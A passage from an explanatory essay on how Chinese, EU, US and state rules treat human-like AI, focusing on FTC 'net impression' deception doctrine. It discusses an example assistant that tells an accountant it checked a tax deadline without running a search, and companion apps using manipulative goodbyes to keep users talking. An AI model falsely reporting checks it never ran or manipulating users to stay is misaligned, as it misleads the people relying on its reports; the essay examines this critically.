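China's rules on human-like AI services, which its internet regulator first published as a draft in December 2025, combine notices with limits on design. The draft required providers to tell users they were dealing with an AI, remind them of this if they showed signs of dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It also banned providers from making it hard to leave a conversation and from designing a service to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. The provision on leaving would apply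 to the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on five companion apps. Those goodbyes worked on people who knew they were talking to an AI, so another notice would have been a poor substitute for that provision.

The EU's AI Act also contains a broader prohibition. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It has no exception for users who know they are dealing with an AI. But the threshold is high, and an extra 80 seconds of conversation would not meet it. A missed tax deadline probably wouldn't either, unless the company had deliberately designed the assistant to discourage checking.

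### When a disclaimer doesn't cure the impression

American consumer law has an older principle that could reach the accountant's assistant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, set out its approach in a policy statement in 1983. A practice is deceptive if three things are true:

1. The company makes a representation, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
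2. It would be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

The commission and the courts judge an advertisement by its overall impression, often called the *net impression*, rather than sentence by sentence. A company can therefore mislead people even if every statement in its advertisement is true, and accurate small print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading impression.

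The defendants in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2006, posted cheques, usually for $3.50, to small businesses and individuals. Under the small print on the back, cashing a cheque signed the recipient up for internet access with a monthly fee. About 225,000 recipients cashed one, but fewer than 1% of them used the service. The court held that the mailing was deceptive even though it contained a truthful disclosure, because it looked like a refund or a payment.

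Under the FTC's advertising guidance, a disclosure may explain or qualify a claim but can't contradict it. A shop that advertises "free delivery" may explain that this applies to orders above $50, but it can't state in a footnote that delivery costs $5.

"I've checked this for you" is a specific claim about what the assistant has done. The notice "AI can make mistakes" doesn't qualify that claim, because an assistant that had checked could still be wrong. A more candid notice, such as "This assistant may say it has checked when it hasn't", would contradict the claim and so might not cure it either. The claim is also material, because it affects whether the user looks up the deadline herself. On these principles, the company's safest course is to prevent the assistant from saying it has checked unless it has run a search.

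The kind word about the busy season is much less likely to break the rule. A reasonable accountant wouldn't take it as information about the product, and it wouldn't affect her decision about the deadline. An advertisement for a companion that "truly cares about you" would be harder to defend, especially if lonely people paid for a subscription because of it.

Unlike the traditional definition of deception, the FTC's test doesn't require the company to intend anyone to believe something false, so it doesn't matter that nobody at the company wrote the sentence. The test also doesn't require that anybody was actually misled, so the practice could be deceptive even if this accountant looked up the deadline.

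If a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Its policy statement gives the example of drug advertisements aimed at doctors. A firm that sells its assistant only to accountants could argue that they all know AI makes mistakes. That would help it against a complaint about an occasional wrong date, but accountants have no special knowledge of whether the assistant ran a search it says it ran.

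The principle developed around advertisements that companies wrote and sent to thousands of people. An assistant generates a new reply for each user, so a company might argue that the reply is not its own representation. Air Canada, in Vancouver, and Google, in Munich, made such arguments about their products and lost, but the Berlin court accepted one.

### The user behind each rule

These rules either give users information or restrict how the system presents itself, and each assumes something about what the user's knowledge can do.

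| Rule | Informs or restricts | Assumption about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Italian commitments | Informs | She will be careful if the warning is in front of her |
| Article 50 of the AI Act | Informs | She needs no notice if the AI is obvious |
| New York's three-hour reminders | Informs repeatedly | She may lose sight of what she knows |
| Washington's ban on claiming to be human | Restricts | She should not receive the false claim, whether or not she believes it |
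| New York's October 2026 law | Restricts, for minors | A child may know and still be at risk; an adult may choose |
| China's draft rules | Both | She may know and still become dependent |
| Overall-impression principle | Restricts | She responds to the whole presentation, not only the disclaimer |

Article 50 and the first ground of *Walters* come closest to the view that an informed user is not deceived. Under both, the user's knowledge removes the problem at issue, although Riehl's knowledge was much more specific than most users'. The Italian commitments also rely on informing users, but do more to ensure that users see the information.

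Repeated reminders make sense only if an impression can persist after users learn the facts that should correct it. But the reminders just repeat those facts, which may be why some researchers doubt that they help. If knowing the facts isn't always enough, the more natural response is to change the presentation, which is the approach of New York's restrictions for minors and China's limits on design.

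Washington's ban and the overall-impression principle are closest to the view that presentation can wrong people it does not fool, because both apply regardless of what a particular user believed. But the legislators may have had the simpler reason that a company often can't tell which users know better, so a rule that protects the uninformed has to apply to everyone.

The rules on identity and emotion would do little about the false report of a search. A company could tell the accountant that she is using an AI, put an error warning below every reply and remove all signs of sympathy, and its assistant could still generate "Deadline checked" without checking the deadline. The law of misrepresentation and the FTC's principle fit this case better, because they concern whether the product's statements to her were true.
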